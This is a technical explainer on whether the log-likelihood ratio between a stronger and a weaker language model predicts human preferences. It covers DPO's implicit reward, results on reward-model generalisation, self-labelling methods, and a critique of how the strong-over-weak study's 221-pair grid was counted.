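# What gap between a weak and a strong language model makes their likelihood ratio track human preferences

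## What a likelihood ratio between two models measures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and two models with different training assign different probabilities. The log-likelihood ratio measures this difference for a single response. It is the response's log-probability under the numerator model, usually the stronger of the two, minus its log-probability under the denominator model, usually the weaker.

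This ratio is of interest because training a chat model to give the responses people prefer takes many judgements about which of two responses is better. Human annotators are slow and cost money. A reward model, a separate network trained on annotators' past choices, is fast, but someone must first pay for those choices. A log-likelihood ratio would need neither annotators nor a reward model. A developer would score both responses with two existing models and predict that people prefer the one with the higher ratio.

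How well the likelihood ratio predicts human preferences depends on the pair of models. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 221 pairs of open models and found that the ratio's accuracy fell to roughly 50%, the level expected by chance, when the two models matched human preferences about equally well. The models must therefore differ in some way for the ratio to be informative, meaning that it orders two responses as people would more than 50% of the time. The question is which difference is needed and how large it must be.

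### What a log-probability reflects

A model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, if the model gives each token in a forty-token response a probability of about 0.37, the total is about −40 in natural logarithms. Every term is zero or negative, so longer responses tend to get lower totals regardless of quality.

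The total reflects different things depending on how the model was trained. A base model has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict text, so its log-probabilities track how common a piece of text is in the kind of material it saw, which can be very different from what people want to read. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good model of text has to represent it, but nobody wants a chatbot to assert it in half its answers on the subject. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model further on example answers, which moves its probabilities toward the style of a helpful reply. However, the model is still imitating and has no information about which of two plausible replies is better. Preference tuning adds that information by training the model on comparisons,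 each made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

### From comparisons to an implicit reward

To learn from comparisons, researchers need some account of how people choose. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

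P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The model is a simplification because it uses the same hidden scores for everyone and treats disagreement as noise.

Suppose the reward is known. The standard way to tune a model π toward it is to maximise the expected reward while penalising the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model from which tuning began:

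maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average log-likelihood ratio, log(π / π_ref), over responses drawn from π. The constant β sets how strongly π is penalized for diverging from π_ref. The penalty is needed because a learned reward is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on, and because without it the tuned model tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

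This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Write the KL term out as an average and divide everything by −β. The task becomes to minimise the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution that takes the reference model and multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

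Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response, and its job is to make the probabilities add up to one. With this definition in place, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second part does not depend on π at all. The first is zero when π equals π_r and positive otherwise, so π_r is the optimum. Taking logarithms of its definition and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

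r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

On its face this formula is useless, because nobody can sum over every possible response to compute Z(x). But Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response. Two responses to the same prompt carry the same β log Z(x), and the Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference between their rewards, so the term drops out:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β [log(π_r(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − log(π_r(B|x) / π_ref(B|x))]

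This leaves the log-likelihood ratio of A minus that of B, times a constant. In this sense, a preference-tuned model carries an implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is based on this result, and adjusts the model until its own ratios fit the comparisons, without training a separate reward model. Because Z(x) differs from prompt to prompt, the ratio can only rank responses to the same prompt. For example, a ratio of 6 on one question and a ratio of 2 on another don't show which answer is better.

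### A worked example

Take one prompt and two responses, with invented but realistic log-probabilities.

| Response | Strong model | Weak model | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −46 | 6 |
| B | −35 | −37 | 2 |

The strong model gives B a log-probability 5 higher than A's, so it is about 150 times as likely to write B. The weak model's gap in favour of B is even larger. B might be a short stock reply that any model readily produces, while A is longer or more specific. Subtracting the weak model's log-probabilities removes the part of the likelihood that both models share, and A then ranks higher, with a log-likelihood ratio of 6 against 2 for B.

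Multiplying that lead of 4 by β and applying σ turns it into a probability. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the implied preference for A is σ(0.4), or about 0.60. With β = 0.5, which they used for summarisation, the same lead gives about 0.88. β therefore changes how confident the prediction is but does not change the order of the responses. Work that needs only the order, including Xu and colleagues', omits β.

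None of this establishes that people prefer A, which has to be tested by comparing the ratio with human judgements. This literature mostly uses two benchmarks for that. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a scoring rule ranks the human-verified better response of two above the worse one, and guessing scores 50%. Arena-Hard measures how often a language-model judge prefers a chat model's answers on difficult user questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Arena-Hard's ranking of models had a 96.7% rank correlation with human votes on similarly hard questions.

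Nearly half of the prompts in RewardBench's four main sections are code or mathematics problems, where the preferred response is a correct solution and the rejected one is faulty. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, partly because annotators disagreed with each other in older collections of raw human choices, which limits accuracy on those collections to between 60 and 70%. A high RewardBench score is therefore good evidence that a rule detects mistakes and unsafe answers, but weaker evidence that it predicts preferences based on taste.

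They also scored fourteen preference-tuned models in two ways, with the ratio to a reference model and with the tuned model's log-probability alone. All fourteen did worse overall without the reference, by between 4.5 and 18 percentage points. The loss fell mostly on safety prompts and trick questions. On reasoning problems, most of the models did slightly better without the reference, probably because many of those pairs differ by only a token or two, so there is little shared likelihood to remove. Three Qwen chat models also gained 25 points or more on ordinary chat without it.

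### The preference term and the remainder

The derivation above starts from a reward and arrives at a pair of models, but it also works in reverse. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) points out that, under mild conditions, for any two models there is some reward that would have turned the first into the second. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, that reward is β times the log-likelihood ratio of the second model to the first. This ratio is therefore a valid reward function even if neither model was tuned from the other, though the preferences it encodes may not be anyone's.

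A little notation makes the doubt precise. Let h(x, y) be the reward that describes people's choices in the Bradley–Terry model, and let k be a positive constant for the pair. Then for any strong model S and weak model W,

log π_S(y|x) − log π_W(y|x) = k · h(x, y) + e(x, y)

where e(x, y), the remainder, is whatever is left once the preference term has been taken away. This is an identity. It holds for every pair because e has no other definition, and it would hold for a different choice of k with a different remainder. It predicts nothing by itself. Its use is to show what has to be true of a pair for the ratio to work.

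Suppose people prefer A to B. The ratio puts A first if

k [h(x, A) − h(x, B)] + [e(x, A) − e(x, B)] > 0

The first bracket is positive by assumption, but the second can have either sign. If the second is negative, the ratio ranks the pair correctly only when the preference difference outweighs it. In the worked example, the ratio favoured A by 4. That might be a preference difference of 5 with a remainder of 1 against it, or a preference difference of 1 with a remainder of 3 also in A's favour. The four log-probabilities are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires human labels over many comparisons.

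The same inequality shows why a bigger gap between the models doesn't always give a better signal. Suppose the preference difference on a comparison is 3 and the remainder opposes it by 2, so the order is right. A stronger numerator model might raise the preference difference to 4 and the opposing remainder to 5, which makes the order wrong. If both figures double, the ratio gets larger but the order doesn't change. A wider gap corrects a wrong order only if it makes the preference difference grow faster than the opposing remainder.

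If DPO reached its exact optimum on people's true reward, k would be 1/β and the remainder would be −log Z(x), which cancels because it is the same for both responses. In practice, preference tuning uses a finite sample of comparisons and stops short of the optimum. Lambert and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of DPO models generalize poorly to older preference datasets.

For other pairs the remainder can be large, and some of it comes from mundane sources such as length. If a strong model predicts all fluent English better than the weak one by 0.05 per token, a 200-token response gains 10 and a 50-token response gains 2.5. The longer response then starts 7.5 ahead regardless of merit, nearly twice the lead that decided the worked example. The choice of denominator also matters. When Lambert and colleagues replaced a DPO model's proper reference with a similar model built on a different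 base, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, even though the tuned model was unchanged. The differences between the two base models probably outweighed the effect of the tuning.

Christian and colleagues examined what such differences consist of. They asked small instruction-tuned models from two families, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, to name the greatest thing ever in one word. They then scored each of the more than 85,000 tokens in the models' shared vocabulary by how much more Llama favoured it than Gemma did. The raw log-likelihood ratio didn't work as a score because tokens that neither model would ever produce have tiny probabilities, and the logarithms of tiny probabilities differ by large but meaningless amounts. So they weighted each difference by the average probability the two models gave the token. "Freedom" scored highest. The Markdown asterisks that make text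 bold scored lowest, and "Love" scored second lowest.

A reward that ranks freedom over love and plain text over bold reflects a real difference between two models, but it is hard to see as a measure of quality, because people disagree about the first ranking and mostly do not care about the second. The pattern also held beyond the two small models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the difference between their scores grew with model size, with one exception. One prompt with one-word answers is weak evidence about full-length responses. Still, the result is an example of a difference that is unrelated to answer quality and grows with model size, which is the problem the inequality describes.

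### Kinds of gap, and where they lie

"Strong" and "weak" can refer to a gap in capability, alignment, or training distribution. A capability gap is a difference in what two models can do, and it usually comes from size or pretraining. For example, a small and a large base model trained on the same text differ almost only in capability. An alignment gap is a difference in how well the models' answers match human preferences, and it usually comes from preference tuning, as between an SFT model and the DPO model made from it. A training-distribution gap is a difference in the data the models learned from, as between Gemma and Llama, or between two copies of one model when only one is trained further on code.

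The alignment gap is most directly connected to the preference term. A capability gap may also contribute, since people tend to prefer correct answers and a more capable model should assign those answers more probability. But the capability gap also brings general differences in fluency, which belong in the remainder. The contribution of a training-distribution gap depends on whether the extra data is related to what people want.

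Real pairs of models differ in all of these ways at once, and the measures used to compare them mix the differences together. Xu and colleagues define the alignment gap between two models as the difference in their Arena-Hard scores. Meta's official instruction-tuned Llama was an exception to their pattern, because it has a high Arena-Hard score but did not behave in the ratio as that score predicted. They suggest that Meta's intensive supervised fine-tuning had probably raised the score without making the model better aligned. That is a guess, but a plausible one, because a judge comparing two answers rewards both capability and alignment, so a gap in Arena-Hard scores is best read as a mixture of the two.

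The likelihood ratio is often used to train or steer a target model, which may be neither of the two models that form the ratio, so there can be more than one gap. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) forms the ratio from a 3-billion-parameter model before and after preference tuning, and its target is a model from the same family with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two models in the pair differ in alignment, while the target differs from them mainly in being more capable. Ordinary weak-to-strong generalisation, where a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels ends up performing better than the weaker model, needs no pair, so the only gap is between supervisor and target.

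Experiments differ in which of these gaps they can detect. Scoring a ratio on RewardBench tests only the pair of models that form it. Training a target model on the ratio's labels and then scoring the target on Arena-Hard tests the pair and the target together, so a poor result may mean either that the labels were bad or that they were good but the target had little to learn from them.

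## A preference-tuned model against its own starting point

The derivation of the implicit reward applies specifically to the ratio of a DPO model's likelihood to that of the reference model it started from. The two models differ almost purely in alignment, so their log-likelihood ratio should be the most likely to track human preferences. In experiments it does track them, but less reliably than the exact formula suggests, and its accuracy can depend heavily on how a response is worded.

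### When the ratio equals the reward

The implicit reward matches the reward behind people's choices if training reached its optimum, the likelihood ratio's denominator is the true reference model, and the training comparisons cover the responses being scored. A developer who keeps the starting model can easily meet the second condition. When Lambert and colleagues swapped in a different reference model, the implicit reward matched people's preferences much less well. The first and third conditions almost never hold in practice.

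The optimum here means matching the share of people who would choose each response, which a finite dataset doesn't reveal. Suppose response A's reward is 1 higher than B's, so 73% of people would choose A. A typical dataset has only one label for this comparison. If that label is A, the DPO loss keeps falling as the ratio's lead for A grows, and a perfect fit would need an infinite lead. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theoretical work by Fisch and colleagues that found this drift toward infinite implicit rewards. Developers stop training long before that point, so the size of the lead depends partly on when they stop. An inflated lead for A still ranks the two responses correctly, but if the one label came from the 27% who would choose B, training pushes toward the wrong order.

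A bigger problem is that the training comparisons include almost none of the responses anyone wants to score. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios in each comparison, so a response that appears in no comparison doesn't enter the loss. Its ratio changes only as a side effect of training on other responses, and nothing in the derivation ensures that these changes follow people's preferences.

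### Accuracy against a trained reward model

Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar data compared with learning an explicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) gave an early answer in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They built two scoring rules from the same language model and set of comparisons: the implicit reward after DPO, and a trained reward model, which adds a linear layer to the language model so that it outputs a single score.

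Lin and colleagues repeated this with three models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and three training sets. In HH-RLHF, people chose between replies in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In Chatbot Arena, they chose between two chatbots' answers. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 chose between responses from several models, so experiments that train and test on UltraFeedback measure agreement with GPT-4 and only indirectly with people. The researchers tested each rule on held-out comparisons from its own training set and on five other datasets.

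On held-out comparisons, the implicit reward and the trained reward model were about equally accurate, averaging 76.7% and 76.6% over the nine combinations of model and training set. On the other datasets, the averages fell to 63.5% and 66.3%, and the trained reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the experiments. Even the trained reward model lost about ten points, much more than the roughly three-point gap between the two, so most of the implicit reward's drop came from the unfamiliar data.

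The other datasets differ from the training data in many ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B with one change at a time. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. Then they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and replaced the responses with ones from Llama 3 models. The implicit reward did worse than the trained reward model in both tests. But after training on Chatbot Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about a point more accurate than the trained reward model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. After training on HH-RLHF, it was five points less accurate on Nectar.

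The implicit reward also did worse than the trained reward model when they used the scores to train a model. They tuned Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, had it write eight responses to each of a new set of prompts, and trained it again on the best and worst of the eight. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare a chatbot's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for the advantage of longer answers. The DPO model started with a win rate of 10.1%. After two rounds, it reached 13.9% when they picked the best and worst responses with the trained reward model, and 11.1% when they used the implicit reward.

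### Why wording matters

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the deficit to how each kind of reward depends on individual tokens.

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it turns the text so far into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A trained reward model scores a response with a linear function of this representation. Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a comparison changes the score of some other response, assuming that the representations themselves stay fixed:

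Δr(new) ≈ η g ⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

Here η is the learning rate, g is a positive number, each h is a representation, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point the same way. The score rises if the new response is more closely aligned with the chosen response than with the rejected one, regardless of the words it contains.

Training changes the implicit reward by changing the probabilities of particular tokens, which must add up to one, so raising one lowers others. Suppose a model can answer "yes" (probability 0.5), "certainly" (0.25), "no" (0.2) or "nope" (0.05), and training on a comparison of "yes" over "no" adds 0.1 to its raw score for "yes" and subtracts 0.1 from its raw score for "no". After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the log-probability of "yes" has risen by about 0.07 and that of "no" has fallen by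 about 0.13. The log-probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" have fallen by the same amount, about 0.03, although "certainly" means the same as "yes". The ratio now ranks "yes" above "no", but it doesn't rank "certainly" above "nope".

Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed representations and one-token responses, the implicit reward stays at exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from the training data, however long the model trains. A trained reward model can still rank such pairs correctly if their representations separate good responses from bad ones. The ratio fails here because the training data doesn't cover these tokens, even though the denominator is the true reference and the model fits every training comparison. In longer responses, the effects of many tokens add up, and the total can lower the reward of a response that means the same as a chosen one.

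A small experiment produced this reversal. Razin and colleagues trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen response always agreed, in one of four hand-written wordings such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected response always disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked these wordings perfectly, even on new prompts. The researchers then tested paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The trained reward model scored 100% and the implicit reward about 2%. Guessing would score 50%, so the implicit reward ranked almost every pair backwards. This is good evidence that a reversal can happen, but the test had only two paraphrases on each side, so it is a poor guide to how often reversals occur.

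Razin and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and tested on 200 held-out ones. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish, which changes the tokens but keeps the meaning. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found 39 faithful. They also used mathematics and code problems to test a change of subject.

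| Test data | Trained reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH, a second mathematics set | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The implicit reward was less accurate on every version of UltraFeedback, but it was already more than ten points behind on the original wording, and paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rules by 6 to 7 points. Razin and colleagues attribute the initial gap to the same mechanism, since held-out responses deal with familiar kinds of questions in new words. That explanation is reasonable, but these figures alone don't rule out another cause.

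Training on mathematics gave clearer evidence. After training on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, the trained reward model and the implicit reward were both about 97% accurate on held-out problems from the same set. On RewardBench's mathematics problems, which cover the same subject in different wording, the trained reward model was 98.8% accurate and the implicit reward was 51.5% accurate.

Unlike Razin and colleagues, Lin and colleagues found no deficit on held-out data from the training set, perhaps because they trained on far more comparisons, about 100,000 for UltraFeedback. A larger set contains more wordings, so fewer test responses are new to the model. The two papers' results also differ on new subjects. In the table, the implicit reward holds up well on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. But when Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback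 and tested it on RewardBench's reasoning problems, which include both subjects, the implicit reward scored 71.7% and the trained reward model 83.0%. Any advantage on new subjects therefore seems to depend on the model or the training set.

Razin and colleagues also tested other explanations for the deficit and proved that a popular one is wrong. It holds that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model has to become able to write good responses, while a trained reward model only has to recognise them. But a model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 5, that factor is about 150. A model that wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts would then do so at most about once in seven million, though its ratio would still be higher for every correct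 answer than for any incorrect one.

They confirmed this with the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is much easier than writing one. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points, the implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the trained reward model. The model that supplied the implicit reward didn't produce a single valid route when asked for one.

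The implicit reward also differs from a normal trained reward model in that it divides by a reference model's likelihood and uses the representations of unfinished responses. Either difference could have explained the results, so Razin and colleagues trained an implicit reward without a reference model, and changed the trained reward model to average the representations from every position in the response. With Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern of results stayed the same in both cases.

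### Labelling a model's own responses

Despite these weaknesses, several researchers have used the implicit reward to label new training data, and the models they trained on it improved. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, started from Zephyr-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of about 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues labeled the response with the highest implicit reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, then ran DPO again on these pairs. After two rounds, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 12.7% to 20.7%, and Llama's from 18.2% to 27.6%. They found no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

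Most of Zephyr's gain depended on a correction for length. Without it, the responses the ratio ranked first averaged 1,031 characters longer than those it ranked last. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a small penalty per character, chosen to make the average lengths about equal. When they trained Zephyr for one round on self-labelled data alone, the uncorrected ratio raised its win rate by only 0.6 points, to 13.3%, while the corrected ratio raised it to 18.9%. They got their best results by also mixing in some of the original UltraFeedback comparisons, which limits the damage from wrong labels.

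Chen and colleagues also checked the labels directly, on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them. A reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback comparisons agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed on 65.6%. This is the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found, but the test favoured the implicit reward. The pairs came from the first-round dataset, where each pair consists of the responses that the implicit reward scored highest and lowest among 16. A scoring rule should be most accurate on pairs whose scores differ most, and the pairs were not selected using the other two reward models' scores.

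*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea to reduce the number of labels needed. Kim and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B SFT model with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, 3.3% of the dataset. Over three rounds, the model then generated two answers to each of 58,000 further UltraFeedback prompts, and the likelihood ratio of the current model to the original SFT model determined which answer was labeled as preferred. Chen and colleagues instead used the model from one round earlier as the denominator. The length-controlled win rate rose from 7.6% for the SFT model to 15.4%. The win rate without length control rose by about 16 points, roughly twice as much, so part of the improvement probably comes from longer answers. Kim and colleagues expected some labels to be wrong, partly because the prompts were new, and gave less weight to the labels that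 looked least certain.

The prompts in both methods stay close to the training data. Chen and colleagues reused prompts from the model's own training set, and Kim and colleagues drew new ones from the same collection. The responses are less familiar, because UltraFeedback's responses came from other models. The implicit reward did poorly in Lin and colleagues' test with replaced responses, which were also less familiar. One difference is that Gemma scored text by Llama in that test, whereas Zephyr and Mistral scored their own. A model already gives a fair probability to the tokens in its own responses, and preference tuning has directly changed their relative probabilities. The ratio may therefore be more informative about a model's own writing than about another model's.

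That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2B also labelled its own responses in Lin and colleagues' training experiment and gained only about one point over two rounds. Its prompts came from outside UltraFeedback, and the procedure had no length penalty. Chen and colleagues saw a similarly small gain without the penalty, even on familiar prompts, so length may have been the main obstacle in both cases. A developer can also subtract length from the remainder without new human labels.

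### What the right reference guarantees

Using the true reference keeps pretraining differences out of the remainder, but it doesn't make the remainder zero. Training may lower the probability of "certainly" along with "nope", or raise the probability of every long answer. These changes are in the tuned model alone, so subtracting the reference's log-probabilities doesn't remove them. The pair is guaranteed to order a comparison correctly only if training has fitted that comparison and its label was right.

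A correct order in the ratio also doesn't mean that the tuned model gives the better response a higher probability. At the exact optimum, the tuned model's log-probability for A minus its log-probability for B equals the same difference under the reference model plus the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose the reference model gives B a log-probability 8 higher than A's, A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, and β is 0.1. Tuning then adds 5 in A's favour, so the log of the ratio is 5 higher for A, but B's log-probability under the tuned model is still 3 higher, which makes the tuned model about 20 times as likely to write B.

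Yang and colleagues regard such cases as a flaw in DPO, because training can lower the loss while the model still favours the rejected response. They add that the training signal weakens as the preferred response's ratio pulls further ahead of the rejected one's, which makes it harder for the model to start favouring the preferred response. These are serious objections if the aim is a model that writes good answers, but a reference model with bad preferences doesn't spoil the ratio for scoring. The ratio depends on how far tuning moved the model toward what people want, so a tuned model that still favours the rejected response can rank the pair correctly if the reference model favoured that response more strongly.

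## 221 pairs of models that differ in alignment

A DPO model and its reference are one kind of pair that differs in alignment. Developers have also released many checkpoints, or saved versions, of the same base model tuned by other methods. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CDR*, an earlier version of the Dr. SoW paper, asked which of these checkpoints make a good pair. They proposed the strong-over-weak hypothesis, which holds that the ratio predicts preferences better when the alignment gap between the numerator model and the denominator model is wider. Their results support putting the better-aligned model in the numerator, but the evidence that a wider gap helps further is weaker.

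### The checkpoints and the hypothesis

The study used ten checkpoints of Llama-3-8B and eleven of Mistral-7B. Each family had a base model, an SFT model and several preference-tuned models, and the Llama family also had Meta's official Instruct model. Arena-Hard scores ranged from 0 for both base models to 16.6 for the best Mistral model and 22.3 for Meta's Instruct model. Xu and colleagues paired checkpoints within each family and measured how accurately each pair's likelihood ratio picked the preferred response in RewardBench's 2,850 comparisons. Pairs with a larger gap in Arena-Hard scores tended to be more accurate.

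The preference-tuned models came from about ten methods. Only two of these, DPO and R-DPO (a variant designed to separate length from quality), train the implicit reward directly. Five of the others have no reference model in their training objective. One of these five, SimPO, trains a model to give the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. The DPO derivation therefore gives no reason to expect the likelihood ratio between a SimPO model and its SFT model to track preferences. Yet nearly every preference-tuned numerator gave an accurate ratio when the denominator was a base or SFT model. This is probably the study's most useful finding, because a developer can use whatever tuned checkpoint is available.

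Xu and colleagues recommend a denominator model with no preference tuning and a numerator model with a high score on Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval. They also recommend taking both models from one family and, if the denominator is an SFT model, choosing a numerator tuned from it. This keeps differences unrelated to alignment out of the likelihood ratio.

### Why equally aligned models give a noisy ratio

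Most of the tuned checkpoints in each family started from the same SFT model, and this helps to explain why accuracy falls to about 50% when two models are equally well aligned. Let S and W be two of them. Each one's ratio to the SFT model has a preference term and a remainder:

log π_S − log π_SFT = k_S · h + e_S

log π_W − log π_SFT = k_W · h + e_W

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the SFT model and leaves the ratio of S to W:

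log π_S − log π_W = (k_S − k_W) · h + (e_S − e_W)

If tuning moved both models equally far toward what people want, k_S equals k_W and the preference term disappears. The remaining term compares the models' errors and disappears only if those errors are the same. Otherwise, there is no particular reason to expect it to match human preferences.

Suppose people prefer response A to response B. Relative to the SFT model, S's preference term favours A by 5 and its remainder favours B by 2, so the ratio of S to the SFT model favours A by 3. W's preference term favours A by 4 and its remainder is zero, so its ratio to the SFT model favours A by 4. Both ratios rank the responses correctly, but in the ratio of S to W, the preference term favours A by 1 and the remainder favours B by 2, so that ratio ranks B first.

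An SFT denominator avoids the problem because it has no preference tuning to cancel out the numerator's. A tuned denominator can still work if its tuning went less far than the numerator's, and it may remove some errors that both models share, such as a bias toward long answers. In the Mistral family, R-DPO worked well as the numerator with several tuned denominators, including KTO, RRHF and IPO. R-DPO and IPO differed by only 2.4 points on Arena-Hard, so a useful ratio doesn't always need a wide gap.

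### Base denominators and iterated DPO

Xu and colleagues arrived at the hypothesis through an experiment with iterated DPO, which repeats DPO using the model from each round as the reference for the next. They took five checkpoints from each family: the base model, the SFT model and the models after each of three rounds of DPO. Arena-Hard scores rose at every step, from 0 to 16.7 for Mistral and from 0 to 41.2 for Llama.

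The third-round model's ratio was more accurate on RewardBench with the SFT model as the denominator than with the second-round model, and the base model consistently gave the highest accuracy. Under the theory of the implicit reward, the second-round model should be the right denominator, because it was the third-round model's reference in training. Xu and colleagues concluded that the DPO implicit reward is a suboptimal special case of the strong-over-weak ratio.

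A short derivation accounts for part of this result. Call the SFT model π_0 and the models after each round π_1, π_2 and π_3. If round t exactly optimised a reward r_t with penalty constant β_t, then

r_t(x, y) / β_t = log(π_t(y|x) / π_{t−1}(y|x)) + log Z_t(x)

Add this up over the three rounds. Every intermediate checkpoint appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels:

r_1/β_1 + r_2/β_2 + r_3/β_3 = log(π_3 / π_0) + log Z_1 + log Z_2 + log Z_3

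The Z terms depend only on the prompt, so they don't affect the order of two responses. The log-ratio of the last model to the SFT model therefore sums the rewards from all three rounds, while the log-ratio of the last model to the previous one contains only the third round's reward. If the three rounds moved the log-ratio toward A by 3, 1.5 and −0.5, the third round alone would rank B first, but the sum would put A ahead by 4.

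The sum's advantage in accuracy has to come from rounds that learned people's true reward imperfectly, because if every round had learned it exactly, each round's ratio would give the same order as the sum. The rounds' errors may average out. Suppose each round moves the log-ratio toward the better response by 1 on average, with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2. A single round then gets the order right about 69% of the time, and the sum of three rounds gets it right about 81% of the time. Adding up the rounds doesn't improve accuracy if they all make the same error.

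The errors in this experiment were probably not independent. Xu and colleagues describe iterated DPO as taking its labels from an external reward function. But Chen and colleagues trained the second- and third-round checkpoints used here mostly on labels from an earlier checkpoint's own ratio, with a correction for length. The last round's ratio should therefore reflect an imperfect copy of the first round's preferences plus a penalty for length. Its poor performance on RewardBench is weak evidence against the implicit reward, because the theory does not imply that those labels would match human judgement.

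The telescoping sum also gives no reason to prefer the base model as the denominator. Moving the denominator from the SFT model to the base model adds one more term, log(π_SFT / π_base), which comes from imitating example answers, without any comparisons. This term may contain useful information about what a helpful reply looks like, but it may also contain a lot about formatting and tone that is unrelated to which reply is better. Only experiments can show whether it helps, and another pair of Mistral models gave the opposite result.

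### What the design of the grid builds in

The figure of 221 pairs overstates the amount of evidence. Ten Llama checkpoints make a 10 × 10 grid of 100 cells, and eleven Mistral checkpoints make an 11 × 11 grid of 121, which add up to exactly 221. But a full grid pairs every model with itself and includes every other pair in both orders. Without the 21 self-pairs there would be 200, and counting each remaining pair once would give 100.

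This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Xu and colleagues describe the 221 as unique pairings. Their heat maps are consistent with it. Each map has a row for every numerator and a column for every denominator, and Xu and colleagues discuss cells in which the denominator is the better-aligned model.

The 21 self-pairs, which compare a model with itself, carry no information. Their likelihood ratio is 1 for every response, so its logarithm is 0 and the two responses tie. These pairs all have a gap of zero, and an accuracy of 50% there would only reflect how the scoring breaks ties.

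The reversed pairs matter more. Swapping the numerator and denominator changes the sign of every log-ratio, so each correct order becomes wrong and each wrong one correct. Barring ties, a pair with gap g and accuracy a becomes a pair with gap −g and accuracy 1 − a, so the two accuracies average 50% whatever the models are. For example, if a SimPO model over its SFT model scores 75%, the SFT model over the SimPO model must score 25%, so a second test is unnecessary.

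To see how much correlation this creates, suppose the likelihood ratio of the better-scoring model over the worse-scoring one always had 70% accuracy, regardless of the size of the gap. The reversed pairs would then all have 30% accuracy and the self-pairs 50%. With the Arena-Hard scores in Xu and colleagues' tables, the correlation between gap and accuracy over the 221 points would still be about 0.79, and it would be the same for any other constant accuracy above 50%. A scatter plot would slope upward because the pairs with a positive gap sit at the upper right and their reversals at the lower left.

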